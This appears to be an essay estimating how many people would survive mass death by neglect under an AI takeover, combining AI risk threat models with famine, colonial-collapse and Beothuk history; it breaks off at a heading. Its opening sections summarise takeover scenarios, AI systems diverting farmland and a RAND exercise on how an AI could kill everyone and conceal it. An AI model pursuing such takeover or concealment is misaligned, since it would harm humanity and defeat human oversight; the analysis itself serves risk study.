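# Survivors, refuges and recovery after mass death by neglect

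## What death by neglect means and how survivors are counted

Death by neglect is death from losing what a person needs to live, such as farmland, water, energy or an income, when nobody intends the death. Famines have killed people this way across whole provinces and countries. Some researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) think it could happen to nearly everyone if a far more powerful actor took over the land and energy that people depend on, or stopped supplying them with food. If most people did die this way, how many would survive, and for how long?

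*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes several ways that all or almost all humans could be killed, which it calls "omnicide". In one of the stories, robots join the workforce in 2030 as legal persons and soon outperform people at almost every paid task. Robots become the main producers and buyers of goods, and people become a minority of the electorate. In region after region, farming then pays less than covering the same land with solar panels and other equipment for machines, and food supplies dwindle. In some places, pollution that poisons people but not machines also rises. People protest, but they have neither the money nor the votes to back their protests, and machines kill the violent ones "as pests". Within a few years of the world giving up agriculture, most of the remaining people have starved or died of other side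 effects of the machine economy.

Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility to guard against, not a forecast. They introduce it as a story in which all humans die, but it ends with the deaths of "most remaining humans", and they never say what happens to the rest.

### Diversion, withdrawal and deliberate killing

Resource diversion means taking land, water, energy or food that people depend on and putting it to another use, such as turning fields into solar farms. Ordinary market prices could cause this. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and that if AI systems also used those resources more efficiently, there would be economic pressure to divert them from human uses. Necessities could then become unaffordable while the economy kept growing.

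Withdrawn subsistence means that people lose the wages, rations, trade or services through which they get food. In the Bengal famine of 1943, according to Dollars & Sense's *Nobel Prize Winner Tweaks Free Marketeers*, a wartime boom priced rural workers on low, stagnant incomes out of the food market. Kulveit and colleagues describe an AI-era version in which people account for so little spending that firms stop making resource-heavy goods for them and the supply chains for those goods lapse.

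Falling wages are another channel. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), if AI workers multiply faster than factories and infrastructure, capable labour becomes abundant while physical resources stay scarce, and wages fall, perhaps below what a person needs to live on. The paper cites estimates by Barnett of roughly a 33% chance that wages fall this far within 20 years and 67% within a century. A person with savings, a plot of land or a state pension can eat without a wage, so inferring deaths from these wage estimates requires a separate argument.

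Diversion and withdrawal can occur together, but they affect the food supply differently. Once solar panels cover the fields, those fields no longer produce food. When wages or rations stop, other people may still have plenty of food, and the outcome depends on whether those who lost support can get it.

Deliberate elimination is killing that aims to leave no member of a population alive. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the US research organisation RAND Corporation, described working with an engineer and a mathematician to find out how an AI could kill every human being using nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. They judged that firing all of the world's 12,000-odd nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality, but some communities would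 isolate themselves, and the AI would have to infect or kill them separately. Climate change looked more complete, because a few hundred megatons of the most potent greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

Vermeer concluded that none of these extinctions could happen by accident. The AI would need to aim for extinction, control the relevant weapons or factories, persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing, and keep running after society had begun to collapse, because completing the extinction would take further action.

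This is some reason, though not a strong one, to expect survivors under neglect, since an indifferent actor has no motive to go after the last isolated communities. The RAND team's "not by accident" finding covers only the three threats they chose. They did not examine the conversion of the world's farmland, or any other process that puts pressure on survivors for decades simply because it is profitable.

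Neglect and killing are also hard to separate in practice. Critch and Tsimerman class an event as intentional if an intent to kill lies behind it, even if someone set out to kill only part of the population and nearly everyone ended up dead. They still class the starvation story as unintentional, presumably because most of the deaths come from the loss of farming, not the killing of protesters. In *john clark levin s shortform*, Levin argues that scenarios in which industrial growth kills people only incidentally are unlikely, because people would fight back.

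Ryan Greenblatt describes a similar mixture in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. In a takeover, misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power. Misaligned here means acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions. Greenblatt separates deaths from industrial expansion, deaths because killing helps the takeover succeed, and deaths because an AI actively wants people dead. Industrial expansion is the closest of these to neglect, though Greenblatt includes under it the killing of people who mildly get in the way. (Researchers also dispute how far an indifferent AI would push such an expansion.) It therefore seems better to sort individual deaths than whole scenarios. In the solar-panel story, a farmer who starves dies by neglect, and a protester whom a machine kills at the fence does not.

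### Refuges, recovery and shared dangers

A refuge, or refugium in biology (plural refugia), is a place where part of a population survives conditions that kill it elsewhere, such as a village that escapes a plague by closing its road. Humanity has many possible refuges. As *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* reports, forecasters point to the large populations that already live in remote and harsh places, and an AI might leave these people alone because they pose no threat, at least until they started to rebuild civilisation. They would still face the side effects of whatever the AI did to the rest of the planet.

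A group that survives the first years may still die out later. A minimum viable population is the smallest group with a good chance of lasting for a stated period. For example, a biologist might look for the number of animals that gives a herd a 95% chance of still existing in 1,000 years. The number depends on the period, the chance and the model used. For humans, Vermeer considers a few thousand people enough to revive the species eventually.

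Most famines involve a temporary loss, such as a shortage that ends when the rains return after a drought. A lasting loss continues because its cause remains. For example, a wheat field under solar panels stays lost for as long as the panels earn more than wheat would. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that two losses can look the same even if only one can ever be reversed, so a description of the damage is not enough to show that it is permanent.

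A count of survivors needs a date. In *my theory of change for working in ai healthtech* (2024), Critch puts most of the probability of extinction through the automation of industry between 2030 and 2040, but has the last survivors dying between 2040 and 2050. On that timeline, a count in the early 2040s would still find survivors, but a count after 2050 would not.

A common cause is a single change that affects every refuge at once. A collapse in atmospheric oxygen, for example, would affect an island, a mountain valley and a polar station. Suppose there are ten refuges and each has an even chance of failing. If their fates are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one half to the tenth power, or about 0.1%. If there is also a one-in-ten chance of a change that no refuge can withstand, the chance of losing all ten rises to about 10%. Another hundred refuges would hardly lower it,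 because adding remote refuges protects mainly against local disasters.

Three terms describe the worst outcomes:

- **Extinction** means that no living human remains. Some forecasts use a looser threshold, such as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Greenblatt adds a time limit and a cause, and counts a takeover as causing extinction only if everyone is dead within 300 years and the takeover is the reason.
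- **Existential catastrophe** means extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, though writers disagree about where the edges of that lie.
- **Permanent disempowerment** means that people live on but lose, for good, any real influence over the future. People could be healthy and well fed on land that machines had left to them, with no say in whether they kept it.

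These can overlap, but they do not always occur together. A group too small or too old to have children is not extinct while its members live, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, even if extinction is very likely to follow. Conversely, a catastrophe that killed billions might leave survivors with a workable way to rebuild civilisation.

### The arithmetic of remaining food

The simplest estimate of how many people would survive a loss of food is a single multiplication. Let *s* be the food that remains, as a share of what everyone eats now, and let *P* be the present population. If all the remaining food goes to people who live, and each of them eats what the average person eats today, then

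survivors = *s* × *P*.

For *P*, Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives a United Nations projection of 8,300,678,395 people on 1 July 2026. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for the same month. The difference hardly matters here, since 1% is 83 million people using the first figure and 82 million using the second.

| Share of present food that remains | People it feeds | Share of people who die |
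|---|---|---|
| 10% | 830 million | 90% |
| 1% | 83 million | 99% |
| 0.01% | 830,000 | 99.99% |
| 0.0001% | 8,300 | 99.9999% |

The last row corresponds to one field in a million, if all fields yielded the same. To bring the number below 5,000, the remaining share would have to fall below about 0.00006%, or six parts in ten million. On these figures, a loss of food would threaten the species only if it were almost total. This is the main reason to think that neglect would leave survivors.

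Vermeer makes the same kind of calculation for disease and finds that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. That number matches the third row of the table, but the survivors' situation is different. After a plague, the survivors inherit the farms and grain stores of everyone who died. Those who survive the loss of farmland have no such surplus. They have just enough to eat, and for a time they live among a much larger number of people who are starving.

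The multiplication's first assumption is that food reaches the people who will survive. If 1% of the food remained and everyone shared it equally, each person would get a hundredth of a normal diet and everyone would die. If people who later starve eat nine-tenths of the remaining food, the 83 million survivors in the table become 8.3 million. Fighting over the food would cut the number further, as would food lying far from anyone who could eat it. But people can live on less than they eat now, and a ration one-third smaller would feed 50% more people. The formula doesn't show who ends up with the food, so evidence on that has to come from actual famines.

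The calculation also holds the remaining share steady, which is reasonable if the loss is temporary but doubtful if it lasts. If solar panels pay better than wheat on 99% of the world's farmland, they may well eventually do so on the last 1%. Suppose the remaining share starts at 1% and then halves every year. The food that fed 83 million people feeds about 81,000 after ten years and about 2,500 after fifteen. The early figures would look reassuring but would be a poor guide to the final number of survivors. If the diversion stopped because the remaining land was too poor or too remote to be worth taking, survivors could keep living off that land and perhaps plant more.

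Finally, the place where the food grows has to stay habitable. Critch and Tsimerman's story includes pollution that is toxic to people. Critch's earlier *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) goes further. It describes a "production web" of automated companies that trade mostly with one another. These companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, including farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, until humans can no longer survive. Redwood Research lists boiled oceans and a biosphere dismantled for energy and materials among the possible results of industrial expansion. Any of these would be a common cause. A hidden valley with good soil and a full granary might hold 0.0001% of the world's food, but people could not live there without breathable air.

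## Famines: how many died and who lived

Famines are the best-documented cases of large populations losing their food. About one person in eight died in the Irish famine of the 1840s, and in the worst famines of Cape Verde, a group of islands off West Africa, the share may have exceeded four in ten. No known famine has killed everyone in a country. How reassuring this is depends on what kept the survivors alive and whether the same things would be available in a future loss of food.

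### Counting the dead

Historians measure a famine by its excess deaths, meaning the deaths that occurred minus those that would have occurred anyway. Few governments keep good death records in the middle of a famine, so the number usually comes from a subtraction between two censuses:

excess deaths = starting population + births − net emigration − final population − normal deaths.

*Famine Disease and Famine Mortality* (Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 1999) estimates that the Irish famine killed about 1.1 million people. The paper projects the 8.2 million people in the 1841 census forward to 1846, adds the births of the next five years (fewer than usual, because hungry people have fewer children), and subtracts the emigrants and the 6.6 million people in the 1851 census. This leaves about 1.9 million deaths in those five years. Subtracting the deaths expected at Ireland's normal rate, about 24 per thousand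 people each year, gives the estimate of 1.1 million.

The 1851 census also tried to count the dead directly, mostly by asking households which relatives they had lost. It recorded only 985,000 deaths, or 52% of the estimated total. In many homes everyone had died or left, so nobody was there to answer. The count was therefore least complete where the fewest people survived. In Connacht, the worst-hit province, it included only about 35% of the estimated deaths.

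The ranges for other famines are wider. *Making Famine History* (Ó Gráda, 2007) gives academic estimates of 15 million to 43 million deaths for China in 1959–61. Estimates for Bengal in 1943–44 run from 0.8 million to 3.8 million, though most scholars now accept about 2.1 million. Officials sometimes had reason to play deaths down. The Secretary of State for India put deaths in Bengal at about 1,000 a week when the true figure was about 40,000.

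The assumed "normal" death rate can affect an estimate as much as the count of deaths does. For the war and hunger in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Our World in Data (2017), a research site, describes estimates of 2.8 million and 863,000 deaths for 2001–07, which differ mainly in how many people they assume would have died in peacetime. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Famine dataset Methods Annex* (2025), there is no straightforward way to compare a colonial administrator's rough count with modern demographic work. The shares below are precise enough to distinguish 3% from 12%, but not 12% from 13%.

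### Deaths as a share of the population

Most of the figures in this table come from Ó Gráda's 2007 article. The range for the Chinese share comes from Our World in Data's *Do famines curb population growth?* (2018), and the Cape Verdean figures come from Oliveira's *Estado, seca e fome em Cabo Verde*, a history of drought and famine on the islands.

| Famine | Excess deaths | Share of population |
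|---|---|---|
| Cape Verde, 1830–33 | 30,000 | 42% |
| Cape Verde, 1863–64 | 20,000–30,000 | 40% |
| Cape Verde, 1941–43 | 24,500 | 22% |
| Ireland, 1740–41 | 300,000 | 13% |
| Ireland, 1846–52 | 1 million | 12% |
| France, 1693–94 | 1.5 million | 7% |
| Finland, 1868 | 100,000 | 7% |
| Soviet Union, 1932–33 | 5–6 million | 4% |
| Bengal, 1942–44 | 2 million | 3% |
| China, 1959–61 | 15–33 million | 2–5% |

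For comparison, one test that relief agencies now use to declare a famine is a death rate of two per 10,000 people per day. At that rate, a population would lose about 7% of its people in a year, including those who would have died anyway.

China's famine killed the most people of any in history, but it is near the bottom of the table by share of population killed. That share also depends on the area measured. The 4% for the Soviet Union is a national average, and Kazakhstan suffered worst, so the Kazakh share must have been higher. The later Soviet famine of 1946–47 killed about 0.7% of the whole population but about 5% of the people in Moldova. According to Ó Gráda's *Ireland's Great Famine*, deaths in Ireland ranged from a quarter of the population in some western counties to almost none in Down and Wexford. Drumcoggy, a mountain district in the west, lost almost two-thirds of its people,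 though that figure includes those who left.

Cape Verde probably lost the highest shares of its population of any whole territory. An earlier famine there, in 1773–75, may have been even worse. It killed about 20,000 people from a population that historians until recently put at 28,368, which would be seven in ten. I would not rely on that figure, because the islands had no reliable counts before the modern censuses. It could be too high, but Oliveira notes that the nineteenth-century tolls may be too low.

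Isolation seems to be a large part of why Cape Verde did so much worse than Ireland or Bengal. Ó Gráda's article mentions two other losses of about a third: up to a third of the people of Niger in a famine in 1931, and about a third of the inhabitants of Leningrad, some 800,000 people, during the German blockade in the Second World War. Cape Verde lost a larger share than Leningrad, even though nobody set out to starve the islanders. In both places, it was hard for food to get in and for people to get out. This is a problem for the idea of a remote refuge, because the distance that protects people from a plague or an army also cuts them off from food.

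A famine that killed around 4,000 people on São Tiago, in Cape Verde, is a close historical match for death by neglect. Portuguese officials had added to the islands' isolation by not letting the islanders own boats (Brooks 2006, *Cabo Verde*). One visiting captain thought the purpose was to stop people leaving with passing ships. In 1690, towards the end of the famine, a French traveller found hungry people living on wild beans and fruit. They ate no fish because they had no boats, while the crews of the French ships caught large numbers of fish off the same shore. Brooks argues that fishing and trade between the islands might have saved thousands of lives.

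### Why the deaths stop

Most famines begin with a partial shortage. Potato blight destroyed about a third of the Irish crop in 1845 and nearly all of it in 1846, but only about a third of the population lived almost entirely on potatoes. The blight struck across Europe, but no other country depended as heavily on the potato or lost people on that scale.

Severe harvest failures also seldom occur in consecutive years. Ó Gráda examined sixteen series of crop figures from six countries, mostly from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. In twelve of them, consecutive shortfalls of more than 20% each occurred in fewer than 2% of years. But many of the worst famines, including those in Ireland in the 1840s and Finland in the late 1690s, followed consecutive failures.

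When food runs short, people eat less before they die, so the share of people who die can be much smaller than the share of food missing. The Soviet harvest of 1946 was a sixth smaller than the already poor harvest of 1945, but the famine killed about 0.7% of the population. Ó Gráda thinks most of those deaths could have been avoided if the government had taken less grain from the countryside and stopped exporting it.

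Deaths can also far exceed what a food shortage alone would explain, because people can lose the means to buy food (withdrawn subsistence). After a famine in India in 1860–61, government investigators concluded that people in such years mainly lacked work, not food. In 1880, a later commission explained that labourers without savings starved when their wages stopped, even where there was food to buy. Ó Gráda cautions that historians have found little evidence of famines without any fall in the food supply.

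As people die or leave, the remaining food is shared among fewer people. Suppose a region has 70% of the food its people need to stay alive. Once 30% of them have gone, there is enough for the rest, provided it reaches them and the harvest does not shrink further. The harvest can easily shrink, because some of those who died or left would have planted the next crop, and those who stay may be too weak to work.

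About a million people emigrated from Ireland during the famine, which improved the chances of survival for most of those who stayed. But the poorest could not pay the fare. *The Next World and the New World* (Ó Gráda, 2018) quotes a priest who watched the better-off farmers and labourers flee to America in 1849 and leave the most miserable behind.

In famines, people who have land, food stores or money, or can still earn money to buy food, generally outlast those who have only their labour to sell. Between 1841 and 1851, the number of farm labourers in Ireland fell by 24% and the number of farmers by 14%, while the number of millers and bakers rose. These figures fit the pattern, though they mix deaths with emigration and changes of job.

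Relief from elsewhere can keep people alive during a famine. At their peak in 1847, public soup kitchens in Ireland fed three million people a day, more than a third of the population, and deaths seem to have fallen while they were open. The government closed nearly all of them that August and left the poor to workhouses that depended on local taxes. Hunger and disease killed almost as many people in the workhouses in 1849–50 as they had in 1847–48.

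In Cape Verde, the drought of 1947–49 killed about a fifth of the islanders. The Portuguese government introduced a relief plan in 1959–60, and the drought of those years caused no deaths. The government revived the plan when another extreme drought began in 1968, again with good results. Since the rains had failed each time, the difference in deaths came from the government's response.

Finally, harvests return. Most famines last a year or two at most, and even Ireland's lasted only four or five.

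### Who dies, and of what

Young children and people past middle age make up most of the dead. Children under five usually account for between half and two-thirds of excess deaths, according to Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013). Older children are normally the least likely to die, so a modest number of extra deaths raises their death rate steeply. *Infant and child mortality in the Netherlands 1935–47* (de Zwarte, Ekamper and Lumey, 2023) reports that the largest proportional increase was at ages 5 to 14 in Ireland, Finland, Bengal and several other famines. In the Dutch famine of 1944–45, it found the clearest effect in infants, whose death rate roughly tripled. Dutch schoolchildren had extra meals from soup kitchens, and relief workers moved over 40,000 children out of the hungry cities.

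Women survive famines better than men, probably because they carry more fat and less muscle for their size. The gap is widest when people die of starvation rather than disease. In Ireland women and girls accounted for 41% of reported deaths from starvation but about half of those from cholera.

In most famines, most of the dead are killed by infectious disease rather than literal starvation. In Connacht, literal starvation accounted for about 5% of excess deaths, dysentery and diarrhoea for 16%, and "fever" (mainly typhus, typhoid and relapsing fever) for 24%. Mokyr and Ó Gráda explain how hunger leads to infection. Severe hunger weakens the immune system, and people eat spoiled or unfamiliar food that damages the gut. Many travel in search of help and carry infections with them, while those who stay at home become too weak to fetch water, wash clothes or gather fuel. Infection also spreads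 to people who have enough to eat, and it killed many Irish doctors and clergymen.

Leningrad was different. The authorities kept public health measures going, and fewer people died of typhoid, typhus and dysentery in December 1941, at the height of the hunger, than in December 1940, before the blockade. A third of the city still died, mostly of starvation. This is only one city, but it suggests that clean water and medicine save many lives when food is scarce and far fewer when there is hardly any. The shares in the table may therefore overstate how deadly a moderate shortage would be for a population with modern medicine, and they cannot be used to estimate deaths from a nearly complete loss of food.

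The ages of the dead also affect how a population recovers. A famine that mainly kills infants and old people leaves many adults who can have children once they have enough to eat.

### Why China recovered and Ireland did not

China's birth rate collapsed during the famine, and by one estimate 25 million fewer babies were born in 1959–61 than normal. The birth rate then rebounded, with more babies born in 1962 than in any year since 1951. Births in 1962–65 exceeded the trend by far more than they had fallen short of it in 1960–61. Many couples had apparently only delayed having children. Our World in Data finds that the famine had almost no visible long-run effect on China's population.

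A population that grows by 2% a year makes up a 5% loss in under three years, a 12% loss in between six and seven, and a 42% loss in about 28. The Cape Verdean figures are rough but consistent with this. They imply about 71,000 people before the famine of 1830 and about 109,000 before the famine of 1941, despite several disasters in between.

Ireland had over eight million people before the famine and about half as many by 1911. Its population began to grow again only in the late twentieth century. One reason is that the blight persisted, and Irish farmers had no reliable defence against it until the 1890s. Chinese farmers, by contrast, could plant the same crops in the same fields once the crisis had passed. By the 1890s, Ireland had also lost its old way of life, in which labourers received much of their pay as potatoes or potato ground. Ó Gráda calls the blight an ecological disaster that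 made a return to the old system impossible. He therefore thinks that public works and soup were never going to be enough, and that the government should have paid for people to emigrate.

But the loss of the potato crop cannot explain a century of population decline. Between 1851 and 1900 about 4.2 million people left Ireland, nearly as many as the 4.6 million who died there. Irish people also married later or not at all, although couples who did marry still had many children. Births exceeded deaths by the most in the districts that the famine had hit hardest. Living standards rose for the survivors, but wages were still higher abroad. Our World in Data therefore attributes most of the later decline to economic and social changes unrelated to the famine. I find this persuasive for the later decades and less so for the first few, when the loss of the potato economy was still pushing people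 out. Either way, the decline was not caused by an inability to recover, and many of the people missing from Ireland's population were living in cities such as Boston and Liverpool.

### From temporary shortages to a lasting loss

If a more powerful actor kept taking farmland all over the world, as in the solar-panel story, emigrants would have nowhere better to go, no unaffected country could send relief, and no good harvest would end the shortage. Birth rates would probably stay low as well, since the usual rebound in births depends on the hunger ending. In besieged Leningrad, a quarter of deliveries ended in a stillbirth or a death within a month.

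Holding land or stores would be the only protection left, and stores run out. The number of survivors would then depend on how much productive land the stronger actor left alone and whether people could keep it. We can't estimate either from how famines usually unfold. Of these cases, Ireland comes closest to a lasting loss because its staple crop stayed unreliable for decades, but the Irish could still grow or import other food, and millions could leave.

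Past famines that killed 12%, or even 42%, of a country's people are also weak evidence about a world that has lost 99% of its food. Estimates for losses that large have to come from models, such as those of nuclear winter.

### The small communities that the lists leave out

The main modern catalogue, the World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2025), lists famines from 1870 to 2024 that killed at least 100,000 people, plus a few well-known smaller ones. Our World in Data's *Famines and the deaths in them* (2025) explains that a number of deaths is used instead of a share of the population because researchers have done little work on how famines changed death rates relative to population size.

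The threshold is sensible for tracking large disasters, but it makes the catalogue nearly useless for finding out whether hunger has ever killed a whole community. If everyone in a community of 5,000 starved, the toll would be a twentieth of the minimum. None of Cape Verde's twentieth-century famines reaches the threshold, although four of them each killed between 17% and 22% of the islanders. Our World in Data's older list used a cut-off of 1,000 deaths, which would still exclude a village of fewer than 1,000 people. A people such as the Beothuk of Newfoundland, who died out in the early nineteenth century, would be too few and too early to be included.

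Lowering the threshold would only partly solve the problem. The Irish census missed most of the deaths in Connacht because so many families had no one left to report them. If everyone in a village died, historians might never learn of it unless a neighbour or an official wrote something down.

This bias matters little to whether hunger has killed everyone in a population of millions since 1870, because someone would have noticed. It matters much more for refuges, since an island or a mountain valley may hold only a few hundred people. Cape Verde's driest islands, Maio, Sal and Boa Vista, had populations this small. When the English sailor William Dampier landed on Sal in 1683, he found five or six men and a poor governor, who told him that no ship had called for three years. By about 1705 the island was deserted. In the drought of 1719–23 the inhabitants of all three islands had to abandon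 their homes. During an earlier drought nearly all the islanders had escaped to São Tiago and Fogo. Brooks presumes they begged passage on ships that had come for salt.

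## Peoples who lost their land, and peoples marked for killing

Famine catalogues leave out most small communities, but colonial records, censuses and archaeology preserve the histories of some of them. Much of this evidence comes from the Americas. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* (Collen, Johar and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that the Indigenous population fell by 75% to 95% after Europeans arrived in 1492. Many writers use a figure of about 90%.

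A fall of 75% leaves five times as many people alive as a fall of 95%. Estimates of the population before 1492 run from 10 million to 120 million, with recent ones mostly between 75 million and 100 million. On those recent figures, a fall of 75% to 95% left between about 4 million and 25 million people. The losses were also uneven. Genetic evidence in Castro e Silva, Ferraz and colleagues (2021), *Population Histories and Genomic Diversity of South American Natives*, suggests that peoples in the west of South America, where the Andean populations were much larger, withstood the collapse better than those in the east.

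### Disease, violence and lost livelihoods

Historians disagree about what killed so many people in the Americas. Under the more widely accepted "Virgin Soil" hypothesis, disease was the main cause. Smallpox, measles and influenza had circulated in Europe and Asia for centuries, and people in the Americas had no immunity to them. Under the rival "Black Legend" hypothesis, disease was one of several causes, along with war, killing, forced removal, famine, poor sanitation and falling birth rates.

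There is good evidence for both disease and killing. Eyewitnesses described terrible epidemics, and a single smallpox outbreak killed about 70% of the Alaskan Haida. But observers at the time could diagnose diseases only by their symptoms. Some scholars also doubt that smallpox could have done so much damage in the first years after contact, because a person who caught it in Europe would usually no longer have been infectious when the ship arrived. Colonial writers also had reason to play down the killing, while early defenders of Indigenous rights may have played down disease to draw attention to the colonists' cruelty. Collen and colleagues consider the relative importance of disease and killing an open question for the Americas as a whole.

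The answer affects what we can learn from the collapse about death by neglect. Colonists took much of the land the dead had left, so people who survived an epidemic could still lose their livelihood.

Records from the Amazon are useful because some groups there first met outsiders in the late twentieth century. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) collects accounts of 117 epidemics that killed over 11,000 people in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. In the median case, disease struck a group of 180 people and killed 32 of them within a year, but death rates ranged from under 1% to 97%.

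Death rates were high partly because everyone fell ill together. Most adults in a large town have already had measles and can look after the sick, but in a small, isolated village where nobody has had it, there may be no one well enough to find food or care for the children.

Kim Hill, one of the three researchers, reached several groups within weeks of their first peaceful contact. Based on that experience, he believes a medical team can reduce deaths almost to zero if it stays on site, treats people around the clock and gives them food. One person died in a band of 25 Ache people contacted in Paraguay in 1978, and nobody died in another Ache group of 35 that a missionary family looked after from 1979. Missionaries also cared well for the Yora of Peru for up to six months, but dozens of Yora died within a few weeks after the missionaries went on leave.

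The Yora deaths are a clear example of death by neglect, since the missionaries withdrew their support, presumably expecting the Yora to manage. These are one observer's recollections of a few small groups, but wider data support them. Death rates fell over the twentieth century, and also as time passed after a group's first contact. Walker and colleagues estimate that an epidemic following a contact in 1963 would have killed about 24% of a group in a year, against 10% for a contact in 2015. It therefore seems wrong to treat disease and lost livelihood as fully separate causes, since the same infection can kill a much larger share of people when nobody feeds and nurses them.

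Isolation did limit the spread of these epidemics. Only three of them clearly reached more than one society, all in the Upper Xingu region of Brazil, where several groups had moved closer together. Elsewhere, an outbreak usually died out in one society before it reached the next. Having many refuges is valuable when a disaster in one is unlikely to spread to the others in this way. The same isolation would help much less against a loss of land, because farms and mines can spread into the next valley whether or not the societies there are in contact.

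### The surviving peoples of Brazil

*Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) has the best data on recovery. It uses repeated censuses of the 238 Indigenous societies in Brazil that are in contact with the outside world. These cover the previous 40 to 50 years in detail, and some estimates go back more than a century. According to the paper, about 75% of Brazil's known Indigenous societies have become extinct since the sixteenth century, and the total Indigenous population fell by over 95%.

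About a third of the census series show a population crash around the time of contact, which the paper defines as the start of sustained peaceful relations with outsiders. In three-quarters of those series, the population fell by more than 80%, and the worst losses reached 99%. Much of the decline came before contact. For 22 groups with earlier estimates, the population had been 5.5 times larger an average of 45 years before contact. The 24 groups with good counts after contact shrank by a further 43% on average and reached their lowest point about nine years after it.

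Across 128 groups, the researchers found that the median of the lowest recorded populations was 108 people, with a range of 2 to 3,086. Three peoples, the Arikapú, the Aruá and the Karipuna of Rondônia, apparently recovered from fewer than ten. Others were close to disappearing when the paper came out in 2014. Only five Akuntsu and four Juma were left, and one man, whom officials called Tanaru, was the last of his people.

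Most groups grew quickly once the crash had ended. About 85% of surviving populations had net growth after contact, typically at 3–4% a year, which is among the fastest rates recorded for any human population. At 4%, a group that has lost 80% of its members regains its old size in about 41 years, and one that has lost 99% does so in about 117. As after a famine, most survivors were of childbearing age. Groups also grew by taking in migrants or merging with one another.

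To estimate the risk of extinction, the researchers simulated groups of between 2 and 1,024 people over the century after contact. Each person's yearly risk of death depended on age, and women had an average of 5.8 children. For the first 20 years, they raised death rates to match the observed effects of contact. They ran each combination of conditions 1,000 times and counted a group as extinct if it fell to a single person.

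The risk of extinction was 98% for groups that started with two people and close to zero for groups of more than 500. Extra deaths or births made the most difference to groups of about 15. In smaller groups, luck mattered more than the average death rate, since a few deaths or several sons in a row could lead to extinction. Walker and colleagues later interpreted these results to mean that even a group of 50 had reasonable prospects of survival.

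These findings are encouraging for small groups of survivors, but there are several reasons to be careful with them.

The most important limitation is that the censuses cover only peoples who survived. If the 238 societies are the remaining quarter, roughly 700 others disappeared and are missing from the data. Perhaps many of them also fell to about 100 people and then died out. The paper concludes that the minimum viable population in the Brazilian Amazon is "on the order of 100 individuals", but a median among survivors can't establish this. It shows that recovery from 108 people is possible, but not how often it happens. The simulation has a similar problem, because its crash is based on groups that survived theirs.

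The simulation also leaves out inbreeding, which matters more as a group gets smaller. The study can't isolate the effects of neglect, because epidemics, slavery, violence and loss of land all contributed to the declines.

Finally, the groups that grew at 4% a year still had land to grow into. Hamilton and colleagues think most of them had far fewer people than their land could support, and they are hopeful for uncontacted peoples only if those peoples keep enough protected habitat. A group of 108 people is in a much better position with a large forest than with one that keeps shrinking.

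A society can also become extinct without everyone in it dying. The Botocudo of eastern Brazil no longer exist as a nation. In *Recovering mitochondrial DNA lineages of extinct Amerindian nations*, Gonçalves, Parra and colleagues (2010) looked for Botocudo maternal lines among villagers living on former Botocudo land. They note that at least 50 million Brazilians carry Indigenous mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. The 75% figure therefore measures lost societies and should not be read as the share of groups in which everyone died.

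### The Beothuk of Newfoundland

The Beothuk were hunter-gatherers on Newfoundland, a large island off Canada's east coast. They are perhaps the closest known case of a whole people lost after a stronger population cut them off from their food. Nobody knows how many there were when Europeans arrived. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Disappearance of the Beothuk* gives 500 to 700, while the historian Mohamed Adhikari, in *Now We Are Natives* (2023), prefers 1,000 to 1,500.

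The Beothuk's food supply was insecure even before then. The sea around Newfoundland is rich in seals, salmon, shellfish and birds, but the interior has few animals apart from caribou. *The Collapse of the Beothuk World* (Pastore, 1989) reports that earlier peoples died out on the island at least three times before Europeans came, very likely because important prey failed to appear.

European fishing crews at first came only for the summer. The Beothuk avoided them and collected nails and other metal from the huts the crews left empty each winter. The Beothuk seem to have lived well at two coastal sites they used between about 1650 and 1730. Bones from one site, Boyd's Cove, show that they ate a wide range of animals.

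Then the newcomers began to stay, and the settler population grew from about 500 in 1700 to 10,000 in 1750 and 60,000 in 1828. English and French settlements had already closed off two important bays in the southeast, and the Mi'kmaq, an Indigenous people from the mainland who had also lost land to Europeans, occupied much of the south and west coasts. From the 1720s, settlers built salmon fisheries along the rivers and kept the fish from reaching the places upstream where the Beothuk caught them. When the Beothuk attacked the nets and workers, the owners posted armed guards. By the 1770s, the Beothuk had lost almost all access to the salmon runs. Settlers were also killing seabirds for their feathers and trapping fur animals inland.

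The Beothuk retreated first to Notre Dame Bay in the north and then up the Exploits River into the interior. After European settlement intensified in the early eighteenth century, they ate less protein from seals and other marine animals high in the food chain, according to *Dorset Pre-Inuit and Beothuk foodways in Newfoundland, ca. AD 500-1829* (Harris, Duggan and colleagues, 2019). The study combined new and published measurements of carbon and nitrogen isotopes in the bones of 31 Beothuk individuals. Seafood, especially from animals high in the food chain, leaves different proportions of these isotopes in bone than land animals do.

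The Beothuk tried to adapt. They built long fences to trap migrating caribou and storehouses for the meat. But animal bones from one late site on the Exploits River show that they lived almost entirely on caribou all year, which no earlier people on the island seems to have managed. As their numbers fell, they had fewer people to maintain the fences. One family buried a child in a woman's legging made of patched scraps of skin.

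The interior of Newfoundland was the poorest land on the island. It couldn't feed the Beothuk for long, and trappers came there for furs anyway. This weakens the hope that people could live on land too poor for a stronger actor to want.

#### Hunger, disease and killing

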